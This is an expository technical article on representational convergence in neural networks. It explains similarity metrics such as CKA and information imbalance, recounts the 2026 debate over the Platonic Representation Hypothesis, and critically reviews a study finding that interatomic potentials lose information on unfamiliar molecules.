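# Why learned representations agree on familiar inputs and lose information on unfamiliar ones

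## Representations, unfamiliar inputs and inductive bias

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to encode the same inputs in similar ways, often despite having different training data. Researchers have reported it in image models, language models and, more recently, models of molecules and materials. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 scientific models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. They found that the models that performed well agreed closely on inputs like their training data. On inputs very unlike those data, they reported that nearly all the models produced similar encodings that lacked information needed for the task.

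A finding like that combines claims about whether models agree, what their encodings contain, and whether their predictions are right. Any of these claims can hold without the others. Two thermometers from a faulty batch can agree on the wrong temperature. A network can encode everything it needs and still make an error when it turns the encoding into an answer. A model that ignores its input and always gives the average answer will sometimes be right.

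### What a representation is

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights adjusted by training to combine the numbers from the layer before. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an input is a representation of that input, also called an "embedding" or "code". *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a representation as a function *f* : *X* → ℝⁿ, which assigns *n* numbers to every input in some domain *X*.

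To read out a representation, a researcher runs the network on an input, stops before the final step and saves the numbers. Edamadaka and colleagues took them from the last hidden layer, just before the layers that produce the prediction. Many of their models keep a separate list of numbers for each atom, so they averaged over the atoms to get a list of the same length for molecules of any size. The network computes its answer from the atom-by-atom lists, which may still contain details that the researchers' averaging removed. The choice of layer also affects how much agreement is measured. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared image and language models layer by layer and found that the final layers never gave the highest agreement and were sometimes far below it.

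The individual numbers mean little by themselves. Two networks could hold the same information with the entries in a different order, or along rotated axes, and no number in one list would match its counterpart in the other. Researchers therefore usually compare how the networks relate inputs to one another. Huh and colleagues describe these relations with a kernel, *K*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) = ⟨*f*(*xᵢ*), *f*(*xⱼ*)⟩, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves the kernel unchanged. If two models both place methane close to ethane and far from table salt, their representations agree on those three substances, even if the raw numbers differ. Representational alignment is the degree of this agreement over many inputs, and researchers measure it with several competing scores.

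### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution for a model if it resembles the model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) divides distribution shifts into two main types. In a covariate shift, the features of the inputs change, as when a classifier trained on daylight photographs of cats and dogs is given a photograph of a cat at night, or a drawing of one. In a semantic shift, the test data contain a new class, such as horses.

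Either change can be small or large. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a wolf is a near case and a lorry is a far one. Papers use these terms differently, though. *COOkeD* (2025) uses "near" for data whose only novelty is new classes and "far" for data that also look different. It treats the night-time cat as in-distribution, on the grounds that a classifier should be able to handle it. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) applies both terms to both types of shift. The degree of unfamiliarity is hard to define, at least for images, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes, and near and far have meaning only relative to a fixed training set.

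Whether a dataset is out-of-distribution depends on each model's coverage, the range of inputs that its training data include. Edamadaka and colleagues use OMat24, a collection of inorganic materials, as their familiar data because most of their models that take in atomic coordinates were trained or fine-tuned on it. Their unfamiliar data are the mostly organic molecules of OMol25. But one family of models in the comparison, UMA, was trained on both kinds of structure, so molecules that are unfamiliar to most of the models are familiar to UMA. These models predict an energy, so there are no classes for a semantic shift to add to, but the inputs differ greatly between the two datasets.

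### Inductive bias

Training data alone never determine what a model should do on other inputs. Suppose a model with two weights predicts *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the answer 2. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits this example perfectly. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) both do, and they also agree on the input (3, 3), for which both give 6. On the input (1, −1), however, the first pair gives 0 and the second gives 2. The data cannot determine which is right, because the training input has no component in that direction.

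A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it end up with one of these solutions and not another. The standard definition, given by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in 1980 and quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the training examples. Mitchell also proved that a learner with no such bias can do no better than memorise. A model therefore needs inductive bias to generalise, and the bias has the most influence where the data constrain the model least.

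Architecture is the most familiar source of inductive bias. A convolution, the basic operation of many image networks, slides one small filter across the whole picture, so a local pattern gets the same response wherever it occurs. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials, describes this as an assumption the designer builds in before training. The assumption suits photographs, where a cat is a cat wherever it appears, but it would suit a form badly if the same tick meant "yes" in one box and "no" in another.

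The input format also introduces biases. Language models receive text in chunks called tokens, and some recent ones have a separate token for every number of up to three digits. Splitting numbers from left to right turns 1234 into "123" and "4", and 12345 into "123" and "45". The token "123" then stands for 1,230 in the first number and 12,300 in the second. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Singh and Strouse found in 2024 that left-to-right splitting harms arithmetic and that splitting from right to left helps.

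The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is a less obvious source of inductive bias. In the two-weight example, gradient descent that starts from zero moves both weights equally and stops at (1, 1). A method that changed only the first weight until the error vanished would stop at (2, 0). For linear problems like this one, *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) notes that gradient descent reaches the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, and that changing the algorithm can change the bias.

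Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another, using three optimisers and the same starting weights. Shampoo produced representations of lower effective rank than the more common SGD and AdamW, meaning that the embeddings varied appreciably in fewer directions. The experiment is small, and they offer it more as a thought experiment than as a new method, but it shows that the optimiser can change the representation as well as the speed of training. Earlier training can have a similar effect. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a pretrained network can have quite different biases from one trained from scratch.

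### Interatomic potentials and rotation

The main evidence on unfamiliar inputs comes from interatomic potentials, models trained on large sets of quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energy of a set of atoms and the force on each atom from the atoms' elements and positions. Physics supplies an unusually clean inductive bias here. When a water molecule is rotated, its energy stays the same (invariance) and the forces on its atoms rotate with it (equivariance). Some architectures guarantee this behaviour. Certain models in the Orb V3 family don't guarantee it but closely approximate it because a penalty during training encourages it. Other models have neither the guarantee nor the penalty and must learn the behaviour from data.

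An invariant embedding stays the same when a molecule is rotated, whereas an equivariant embedding also encodes the molecule's orientation. Edamadaka and colleagues found that equivariant embeddings had a higher intrinsic dimension, which is the smallest number of variables needed to describe how a set of embeddings varies. The extra variables reflect orientation, which does not affect the molecule's energy, so a higher intrinsic dimension does not necessarily make an embedding more useful for predicting energy.

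### The expectation that good models converge

The best-known version of this expectation is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues. It holds that neural networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In its analogy to Plato's cave, images and texts are shadows of one world, and better models recover more of that world. Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons for this convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also have an inductive bias toward simple solutions, which Huh and colleagues argue grows stronger with size.

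They support the idea with an argument about an idealised world of separate events, where every event has exactly one image and one text. A model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At its optimum, the kernel for observations *a* and *b* is

⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*P*(*a* | *b*) / *P*(*a*)] + constant,

where *P*(*a*) is how often *a* occurs and *P*(*a* | *b*) how often it occurs near *b*. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the two. Because images and texts match events one to one, these frequencies are the same in both, and an image model and a text model must arrive at the same kernel up to a constant.

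Real captions leave out most of what a photograph contains, and Huh and colleagues accept that this limits how far language and image models can converge. In their measurements, agreement between the two rose with model ability but reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They also exempt special-purpose systems, for which a shortcut may work better than a model of reality, and a potential that predicts only energies and forces is arguably one of these. Edamadaka and colleagues reasonably reply that all their models are meant to capture the same physics. A more serious gap is that the argument covers only frequencies a model has enough data to learn, so it gives no reason to expect models to represent reality in the same way outside the coverage of their training data.

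By 2026 the dispute had turned to how much structure models share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) finds that agreement about which inputs are neighbours survives a correction for chance, but agreement across whole representations largely disappears. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) finds that image and text models have only coarse categories in common. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflict to tests of different strength and treats global convergence as an open question. However, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves global convergence for an idealised class of models whose paired training examples always show the same scene.

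Huh and colleagues also observed that, among 78 image models, the strong ones resembled each other while the weak ones differed from one another. On unfamiliar molecules, the MIT group instead reports models that perform badly and resemble each other. The group calls this a collapse, a term that needs careful interpretation.

### Four things called collapse

In complete collapse, a network gives every image the same embedding. This can happen in a common way of training image models without labels, where the network learns to give similar embeddings to two distorted copies of one photograph. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) explains that a collapsed network meets this goal perfectly but is useless.

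Dimensional collapse is a milder problem in which the embeddings stay distinct but vary in fewer directions than the network has available. Jing and colleagues trained a standard model of this type, SimCLR, whose embeddings have 128 entries, and computed the covariance matrix of the embeddings over a set of test images. The singular values of that matrix measure how much the embeddings vary along each direction, and some had dropped to zero. Whether this hurts performance depends on which directions are lost. In the experiment of Pascanu and colleagues, the Shampoo network used the fewest directions and had the best average performance across the three tasks.

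Feature collapse occurs when a network maps an unfamiliar input to the same place as a familiar one. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) studies systems that estimate confidence from how close a new input's embedding lies to those of the training data. When features collapse, such a system assigns high confidence to the unfamiliar input. This may happen even when the embeddings as a whole are well spread out over many dimensions.

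The remaining possibility is that embeddings keep their dimensions but lose information the task needs. Suppose a model describes every photograph of a street by ten numbers for colour and brightness. The ten numbers vary independently, so the representation uses all ten dimensions, and a second model that used the same kind of description would represent the same photographs as similar. But neither representation would show how many people are in the street. Such a representation is a low-information code, meaning that it contains little information relevant to the task, even if it varies a lot between photographs.

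Edamadaka and colleagues claim that learned representations lose information on unfamiliar molecules. Their measurements are evidence against a loss of dimensions, since the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings is about 10 for both the familiar materials and the unfamiliar molecules. Feature collapse also fits poorly, because the molecules lie far from the materials in two-dimensional maps of several models' embeddings, although such maps distort distances. Shrinkage is harder to exclude, because a cloud of points that contracts evenly keeps its number of dimensions until it becomes a single point. The embeddings could therefore have drawn much closer together and still have an intrinsic dimension of 10.

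All four differ from "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety from one generation to the next. The source of the training data causes model collapse, but a model trained only on real measurements or careful simulations can still produce a low-information code when given an input far enough from that data.

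## How agreement and information content are measured

To compare two models, *f* and *g*, a researcher runs the same *N* inputs through both and checks whether the embeddings arrange those inputs in the same way. Global scores use every pair of inputs, while local scores use only pairs that lie close together. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, also separate scores that depend on the size of the distances from scores that depend only on their order. Most studies compare models only with each other, not with the property the models are meant to predict.

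### Agreement over all pairs and among neighbours

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the kernels of the two models, the tables of inner products between embeddings. Subtracting the average embedding beforehand gives centred kernels *K̄* for *f* and *L̄* for *g*, and

CKA = Σ *K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ* / √(Σ *K̄ᵢⱼ*² · Σ *L̄ᵢⱼ*²),

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. CKA is 1 if the centred kernels are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating a whole representation or enlarging it evenly has no effect, but stretching it in one direction does. For models that output a single number per input, CKA is simply the square of the ordinary correlation between the two lists of numbers.

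Distance correlation is also global but works with distances. Take the table of distances between embeddings from *f*. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the overall mean. The same steps for *g* give a second table, and with *A* and *B* for the two tables,

dCor = Σ *AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ* / √(Σ *Aᵢⱼ*² · Σ *Bᵢⱼ*²).

Edamadaka and colleagues use this form, although statisticians usually take its square root. Distance correlation can detect curved relationships that ordinary correlation misses. A score of exactly 1 requires the distances in one embedding to be proportional to the corresponding distances in the other. Edamadaka and colleagues are therefore too loose when they suggest that, as the score approaches 1, one embedding becomes a monotonic function of the other. For example, squaring the numbers 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and 16 preserves their order, but the original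 and squared lists score 0.95.

CKNNA is a local version of CKA. It keeps only the pairs in which *xⱼ* is among the *k* nearest neighbours of *xᵢ* in both models. If *α*(*i*, *j*) is 1 for those pairs and 0 for all others,

Align(*K*, *L*) = Σ *α*(*i*, *j*) *K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ*, and CKNNA = Align(*K*, *L*) / √(Align(*K*, *K*) · Align(*L*, *L*)).

The terms under the root use each model's own neighbours, so the score falls when an input's neighbours differ between the models, or when the neighbours are the same but their inner products differ. A simpler local score, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average share of each input's *k* nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. If three out of ten match on average, the overlap is 0.3.

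Edamadaka and colleagues mostly used 25 neighbours and 50,000 structures. When they raised *k*, the number of neighbours, in steps from 2 to 2,500 on one set of materials, CKNNA rose but the ranking of model pairs hardly changed, and they conclude that their local results also apply globally. But 2,500 neighbours is only a twentieth of 50,000 structures, so the test covers larger neighbourhoods but not the whole arrangement. Better evidence for their conclusion is that CKNNA and distance correlation were highly correlated across pairs of models on small molecules.

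### Information imbalance

Swapping the two models leaves all of these scores unchanged. But one representation may contain everything in another and more besides, and a symmetric score cannot show which is the richer. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, introduced information imbalance for this purpose. For each input, find its nearest neighbour according to *f*. Then rank all the other inputs by their distance according to *g*, and note the rank of that neighbour. The score is the average of these ranks, multiplied by 2/*N*:

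Δ(*f* → *g*) = (2/*N*) · ⟨rank in *g* | rank in *f* = 1⟩.

If every nearest neighbour in *f* is also the nearest in *g*, all the ranks are 1 and the score is 2/*N*, which is close to 0 for a large dataset. If the two representations are unrelated, the average rank is about *N*/2 and the score is about 1. *Do Machine-Learning Atomic Descriptors and Order Parameters Tell the Same Story?* (2022) writes the average as a sum over nearest-neighbour pairs, (2/*N*²) Σ *rᵢⱼ*, which is the easiest form to calculate by hand. The score is local in *f* because it uses only each point's nearest neighbour there, but that neighbour can have any rank in *g*.

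Glielmo and colleagues illustrate the direction with points scattered along a curve, where height predicts horizontal position but not the reverse. For one point, the nearest neighbour by height was seventh by horizontal position, while the nearest by horizontal position was 35th by height. Calculating the score both ways distinguishes four cases. Two values near 0 mean the representations are equivalent, and two values near 1 mean they are independent. If Δ(*f* → *g*) is near 0 and Δ(*g* → *f*) is near 1, *f* contains *g*. Two similar values in between mean each representation has some information the other lacks.

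Because the score uses ranks, changes of scale don't affect it and it handles curved relationships well, as *Compressing local atomic neighbourhood descriptors* (2021) notes in a comparison with correlations over all distances. The score depends on neighbourhood size. The same models appeared less alike when Edamadaka and colleagues used more than the single nearest neighbour, so scores computed with different neighbourhood sizes are not comparable. Feature reconstruction error, another directional score, measures how well a fitted map can rebuild one representation from the other.

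### A worked example

Suppose six molecules have the sizes and reactivities below. One model encodes each molecule by its size and another by its size squared.

| Size | Size squared | Reactivity | Nearest neighbour in both models | Rank of that neighbour by reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | size 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | size 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | size 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 49 | 1.1 | size 4 | 4 |
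| 11 | 121 | 6.2 | size 7 | 4 |
| 16 | 256 | 4.4 | size 11 | 2 |

Each molecule has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so every rank is 1. The information imbalance is 2/6 = 0.33 in both directions, the lowest value possible with six points.

We can measure what the models encode about reactivity by replacing the second model with reactivity itself. The molecule of size 7 has a reactivity of 1.1, and its nearest neighbour by size has a reactivity of 5. Three other molecules are closer to it in reactivity, so the neighbour ranks fourth. The ranks for all six molecules add up to 17, so the information imbalance from size to reactivity is (2/6) × (17/6) = 0.94. Random neighbours would have an average rank of 3, which gives an imbalance of 1. The models agree completely about which molecules are neighbours, but those neighbours carry almost no information about reactivity.

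CKA is 0.94 between the two models, below 1 because squaring changes the distances, and 0.36 between size and reactivity. The larger molecules tend to be more reactive, a coarse trend that a nearest-neighbour comparison does not detect. But 0.36 is weak evidence with only six molecules, since randomly shuffling the reactivities gives an average CKA of 0.20.

Information imbalance measures only whether inputs that are close in one representation are close in the other. Even when the imbalance is high, a decoder might still be able to extract the property. For example, all six sizes are different, so a lookup table could recover every reactivity exactly from the size. When both representations come from models, a low value doesn't prove that the property is missing either. Edamadaka and colleagues calculated the score between models, and their case for missing information also rests on the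 models' large errors in predicting energy.

### Counting dimensions

Intrinsic dimension and effective rank describe one set of embeddings at a time. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension starts from the distances *r*₁ and *r*₂ from each embedding to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a cloud of dimension *d*, the share of points whose ratio *μ* = *r*₂/*r*₁ exceeds a given value is about *μ*⁻ᵈ. On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points. In ten dimensions this happens for about one point in a thousand. If *P*(*μ*) is the share of points with a ratio of at most *μ*, then

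*d* = −ln(1 − *P*(*μ*)) / ln *μ*,

and a researcher estimates *d* by fitting a straight line to the measured ratios. The estimate is local, and it misses shrinkage because both distances shrink together. Edamadaka and colleagues chose a related method with 50 neighbours and report that the two agreed closely.

Effective rank is global. It depends on the variances *λ*₁, *λ*₂, … of the embeddings along their principal directions, the perpendicular axes that capture the most variation. Researchers use several formulas, and Shi and colleagues use the participation ratio,

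(Σ *λᵢ*)² / Σ *λᵢ*².

Two directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 2. If one has nine times the variance of the other, the effective rank is 100/82, or about 1.2. Effective rank and intrinsic dimension can differ for curved data. Points spread evenly around a circle have an effective rank of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, since one angle locates each point.

Two representations can have the same dimension without agreeing. In the worked example, size and reactivity each have dimension 1 because each is a single number, but they are nearly unrelated.

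| Score | Scope | Direction | Value for unrelated representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | global | symmetric | above 0, and higher with more features |
| Distance correlation | global | symmetric | above 0, and higher with more features |
| CKNNA | local | symmetric | near 0 if *k* is small compared with *N* |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | local | symmetric | *k*/(*N* − 1) |
| Information imbalance | local in the first representation | directional | about 1 |
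| Intrinsic dimension | local | one representation | does not apply |
| Effective rank | global | one representation | does not apply |

### Width, depth and the search for the best layer

In a space with far more dimensions than there are inputs, random embeddings lie almost at right angles and almost equally far apart. Both centred kernels then approach the same pattern, in which all pairs of different inputs are equally similar, and CKA approaches 1 even if the models have nothing in common. According to Shi and colleagues, randomly shuffling one model's inputs gives an average CKA equal to the square root of the product of the two effective ranks, divided by *N* − 1, where *N* is the number of inputs. Two models that each have an effective rank of 100 would therefore have an average CKA by chance of about 0.1 on 1,024 inputs and 0.002 on 50,000.

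Gröger and colleagues also prove that width inflates CKA between models that have something in common. For real image models tested on the same 1,024 pictures, the score attainable by chance rose with the two models' combined width (correlation 0.88). Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours, not on width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that level is about 0.01.

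Bangachev and colleagues propose another reason for wide models to agree. If an embedding is a sum of directions for separate attributes, such as "furry" or "metallic", a wider model can place those directions closer to right angles, so the attributes interfere less with one another. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that split embeddings into such attributes, on 30 models and found less overlap between the directions in wider ones. The raw embeddings did not become more orthogonal with width, and they take this to refute the explanation from chance. But chance must still account for part of the width effect, because a score that remains after shuffling cannot come from shared attributes.

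When researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, deeper models tend to score higher by chance. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be well above the average. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the best score between unrelated models was higher with 128 layers than with two.

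Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one model at least 200 times, recalculate the score each time, and find the threshold *τ* that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

*s*꜀ₐₗ = max[(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), 0].

A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, while a perfect score stays at 1. When the reported score is the highest across layers, each shuffle must apply to all layers at once, and the search for the maximum must be repeated after each shuffle so that the threshold accounts for it.

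The main comparisons by Edamadaka and colleagues are less prone to both problems because they use 50,000 structures and only the last hidden layer. Their plot of agreement against accuracy on small molecules is more prone to the effect of width because it uses distance correlation on only 1,000 structures.

### One dominant property

Two models may also agree because both encode some obvious property of the inputs, such as the size of a molecule. Suppose that each model has one direction for size and nine more for features that the other model lacks. All the directions are uncorrelated, the nine have a variance of 1 and size has a variance of *v*. In a large sample,

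CKA = *v*² / (*v*² + 9).

CKA is 0.1 on a narrow dataset where *v* = 1, and 81/90 = 0.9 on a dataset where the sizes spread three times as widely, which makes *v* = 9. The models are the same, and size is still the only thing they agree on. CKA rises because it weights each direction by the square of its variance, so tripling the spread multiplies the weight of size by 81.

Local scores, which compare each input's nearest neighbours, are less inflated by coarse grouping than CKA is. If 1,000 inputs form two distant groups of 500, and two models agree only on which group each input belongs to, CKA approaches 1 as the groups move apart. The models still share only about 2% of each input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 1% by chance.

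Ordinary shuffling does not correct for a dominant property such as molecular size, because it destroys the agreement about size along with everything else. The agreement about size therefore still counts as genuine, which it is, but it is not evidence that the models share anything more. Shuffling only among molecules of similar size would test for further agreement, and Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles for grouped data. They also cite a 2022 proposal by Cui and colleagues to use regression to remove the effect of shared input statistics.

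This distortion matters most for unfamiliar molecules. The OMol25 dataset includes biomolecules, electrolytes and transition-metal complexes as well as simple organic molecules, so a few coarse properties may vary enormously. Edamadaka and colleagues subtract the effect of chemical composition from the energies before comparing prediction errors, but they do not correct the embeddings in this way before comparing models.

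### The 2026 dispute over convergence

The evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis came mainly from neighbour scores. Bangachev and colleagues point out that its proposers saw only a very weak trend with CKA. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of image and language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, taking the best pair of layers each time. They then measured the correlation between each score and the language model's ability. Calibration reduced this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, and from 0.65 to −0.01 for a version of CKA that already corrects for small samples. The correlation barely changed for mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, from 0.85 to 0.84, and stayed at 0.87 for CKNNA.

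After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both global and local measures. Calibration therefore left the evidence for some global agreement intact, but weakened the evidence that this agreement grows with ability. Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that representations converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between inputs.

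In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that calibration itself can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA is highest in the layers with the highest effective rank, and those layers tend to set the threshold for a best-of-layers score, though the best genuine match may come from other layers. If the chance level grows faster than the genuine match as models get larger, calibration can cancel or reverse a rising trend. For four families of language models, Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between model size and best-of-layers CKA with image models.

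| Language model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the threshold and the trend survived. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families. This supports their view that global convergence is still an open question, but their data do little to settle it because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each. The results, even the local evidence from neighbour overlap, also depend on how researchers prepare the embeddings. Halfway through the BLOOMZ models, with extreme values clipped and embedding lengths made equal, the trends after subtracting the chance level were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour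 overlap. Without the clipping, they became −1.00 and −0.92.

Measured agreement also depends on the size of the test set. Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap between image and language models collapsed on larger sets, and inferred that the models agree only coarsely. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to scale. An image's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a set of 16,384 images than in a set of 256, so the larger set tests finer distinctions. From the smaller set to the larger, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but chance overlap fell even faster, so the measured overlap rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times. When the number of neighbours was a fixed share of the dataset, the overlap stayed nearly constant.

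In a November 2026 study, Herbst and colleagues traced another part of the dispute to the captions. Koepke and colleagues had reported that the link between ability and agreement does not extend to newer language models. Herbst and colleagues measured the neighbour overlap between each of 21 language models and the image model DINOv3, then correlated it with the language models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.66 on DOCCI, which has detailed captions written by people, 0.46 on the noisy Wikipedia captions, and 0.26 on CC3M, which has short synthetic captions. Shortening the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length reduced the correlation only to 0.59, so length alone does not explain the difference.

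These results support a link between ability and local agreement, but they do not bear on the dispute over global agreement, because Herbst and colleagues used only neighbour overlap. The link also depends on which ability is tested. On DOCCI, agreement rose with scores on ARC, a test of science questions (correlation 0.73), but had no significant relation to scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

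Herbst and colleagues also report scores for comparison. On DOCCI and on COCO, another set of captioned photographs, the overlap between separately trained image and language models exceeded 0.3. That is higher than for CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learn from matched images and captions, but well below the overlap of about 0.5 for two image models or two language models.

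## The evidence from models of molecules and materials

Most of the dispute over images and captions concerns inputs that the models handle well. The best evidence about unfamiliar inputs comes from Edamadaka and colleagues' MIT study of scientific models. Two other groups, at EPFL and Imperial College London, have compared some of the same families of interatomic potentials. Their results seem at first to contradict the MIT study and each other.

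### The 59-model study

The MIT group sampled 50,000 structures from each of five datasets. OMat24 contains more than 118 million inorganic structures, many far from equilibrium, while sAlex contains inorganic crystals at equilibrium. QM9 contains about 134,000 small organic molecules, each with at most nine non-hydrogen atoms. OMol25 contains over 100 million molecular structures, some large and complex. The fifth dataset consists of proteins.

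The comparison includes fewer than 59 independent models, because the published list counts a random baseline, a randomised version of Orb V3, and three language models that appear three times each with different prompts. The claim about unfamiliar inputs rests on a smaller group, because it requires models that predict energies. The list includes 33 trained potentials from six families (Orb, UMA, eSEN, EqV2, MACE and PET). Ten of them are versions of EqV2, so "nearly all models" can mean many variants of a few architectures.

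The potentials learned from quantum-mechanical calculations that use different approximations and assign different baseline energies to each element. To compare their accuracy, the group fitted a linear function of the element counts **c**, *E*ₗᵢₙ = **w**·**c** + *b*, to the true energies and another to each model's predictions. The error is the average difference between what remains:

MAE = (1/*N*) Σ |(*E* − *E*ₗᵢₙ) − (*Ê* − *Ê*ₗᵢₙ)|,

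where *E* is the true energy, *Ê* is the predicted energy, and each has its own linear fit. Subtracting the fits removes the baseline for each element and leaves the part of the energy that depends on how the atoms are arranged.

### Agreement rises with accuracy, with an exception

On OMat24, models with lower energy error aligned more closely with UMA Medium, the most accurate model. On QM9, the most accurate model was a version of Orb V3, and the other models again tended to align more closely with it when their errors were lower.

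The choice of reference probably strengthens both trends. A model's close relatives are likely to resemble it and to share its accuracy. The reference for QM9 is an Orb model, and the list contains eight other trained Orb models. A trend that held after the reference's own family was removed would be better evidence that accuracy itself makes models more alike.

MACE-OFF, a potential trained on organic molecules, is an exception. It predicts QM9 energies well but has low alignment with Orb V3, UMA and the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that MACE-OFF has settled in a local optimum, a solution that works for molecules like those in QM9 but transfers poorly. They point out that Orb V3 does much better on GMTKN55, a more varied set of chemical tests, which supports the claim about transfer. Still, anyone who judged accuracy on QM9 by agreement with the best model would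 have rejected a good model.

The full paper describes the models as "highly aligned" across very different kinds of input. An earlier workshop abstract by Edamadaka and colleagues, which covered 49 models, described the alignment between kinds of input as modest for molecules and materials. The full paper's information-imbalance results for QM9 are closer to the earlier description. Models trained on the same dataset almost always had the same information about the QM9 molecules, but models trained on different datasets often had unrelated information.

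### Familiar materials

On OMat24, the weak models' representations had little in common with those of the strong models or with one another. The information imbalance was high in both directions, so a structure's nearest neighbour in one model was often far from it in the other. The MIT group calls this the first failure regime, in which each weak model has an idiosyncratic representation.

Training data explained the groupings better than architecture did. Versions of eSEN trained on OMat24 were more similar to versions of EqV2 trained on OMat24 than to a version of eSEN trained on MPtrj, an older, smaller materials dataset. This is a good comparison because it sets a shared architecture against a shared training set.

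However, OMat24 is not equally familiar to all these models. Several of the EqV2 and MACE models were trained only on MPtrj, and many of the distorted structures in OMat24 may lie outside the range of that data. Some models may therefore be weak because these inputs are unfamiliar. If so, mild unfamiliarity makes the models' representations diverge, and the similarity reported for molecules appears only much further from the training data.

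### Unfamiliar molecules

The group found a second kind of failure on OMol25. Almost all the models predicted energies poorly, yet the information imbalance between most pairs was low in both directions, which suggests that they had nearly the same information. The models also now clustered by architecture instead of training data. The group concludes that the models collapse onto representations that are set by their architecture and lack features needed to describe large, complex molecules.

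The reported rise in agreement depends on the score. Between OMat24 and OMol25, agreement among close neighbours, measured by CKNNA, fell, while distance correlation, which uses all pairs, rose. Low information imbalance seems to conflict with the fall in CKNNA, since both scores start from nearest neighbours. The explanation may be that information imbalance tolerates large errors in rank when the dataset is large. Suppose that a molecule's nearest neighbour in one model ranks 500th in the other, on average, among 50,000 molecules. The information imbalance is then

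Δ = (2 / 50,000) × 500 = 0.02,

which is almost the value for identical representations. But the 500th neighbour is far outside the 25 that CKNNA counts, so CKNNA could be close to zero for the same two models.

An imbalance near 0 on OMol25 therefore shows that the models place a molecule in the same broad region, perhaps among the same 1% of the dataset. Molecules in OMol25 vary so much in size and broad chemical class that these two properties might be enough to produce this result, and they would also raise distance correlation. "Nearly identical information" is too strong a description, because the models' representations could still differ in everything that distinguishes a molecule from others of its size and class.

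The group also treats neighbours inconsistently. It avoided CKNNA for the plot of accuracy on QM9, on the grounds that the neighbourhoods of unfamiliar inputs may not be meaningful. But OMol25 is at least as unfamiliar to most of the models, and information imbalance relies on the same neighbourhoods.

The embeddings keep an intrinsic dimension of about 10 on OMol25, but this does not show what the ten dimensions describe. They could be the proportions of ten chemical elements. The group also rescaled every embedding so that its largest entry was 1, which would hide any overall shrinkage in the embeddings.

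### Effects of size and averaging

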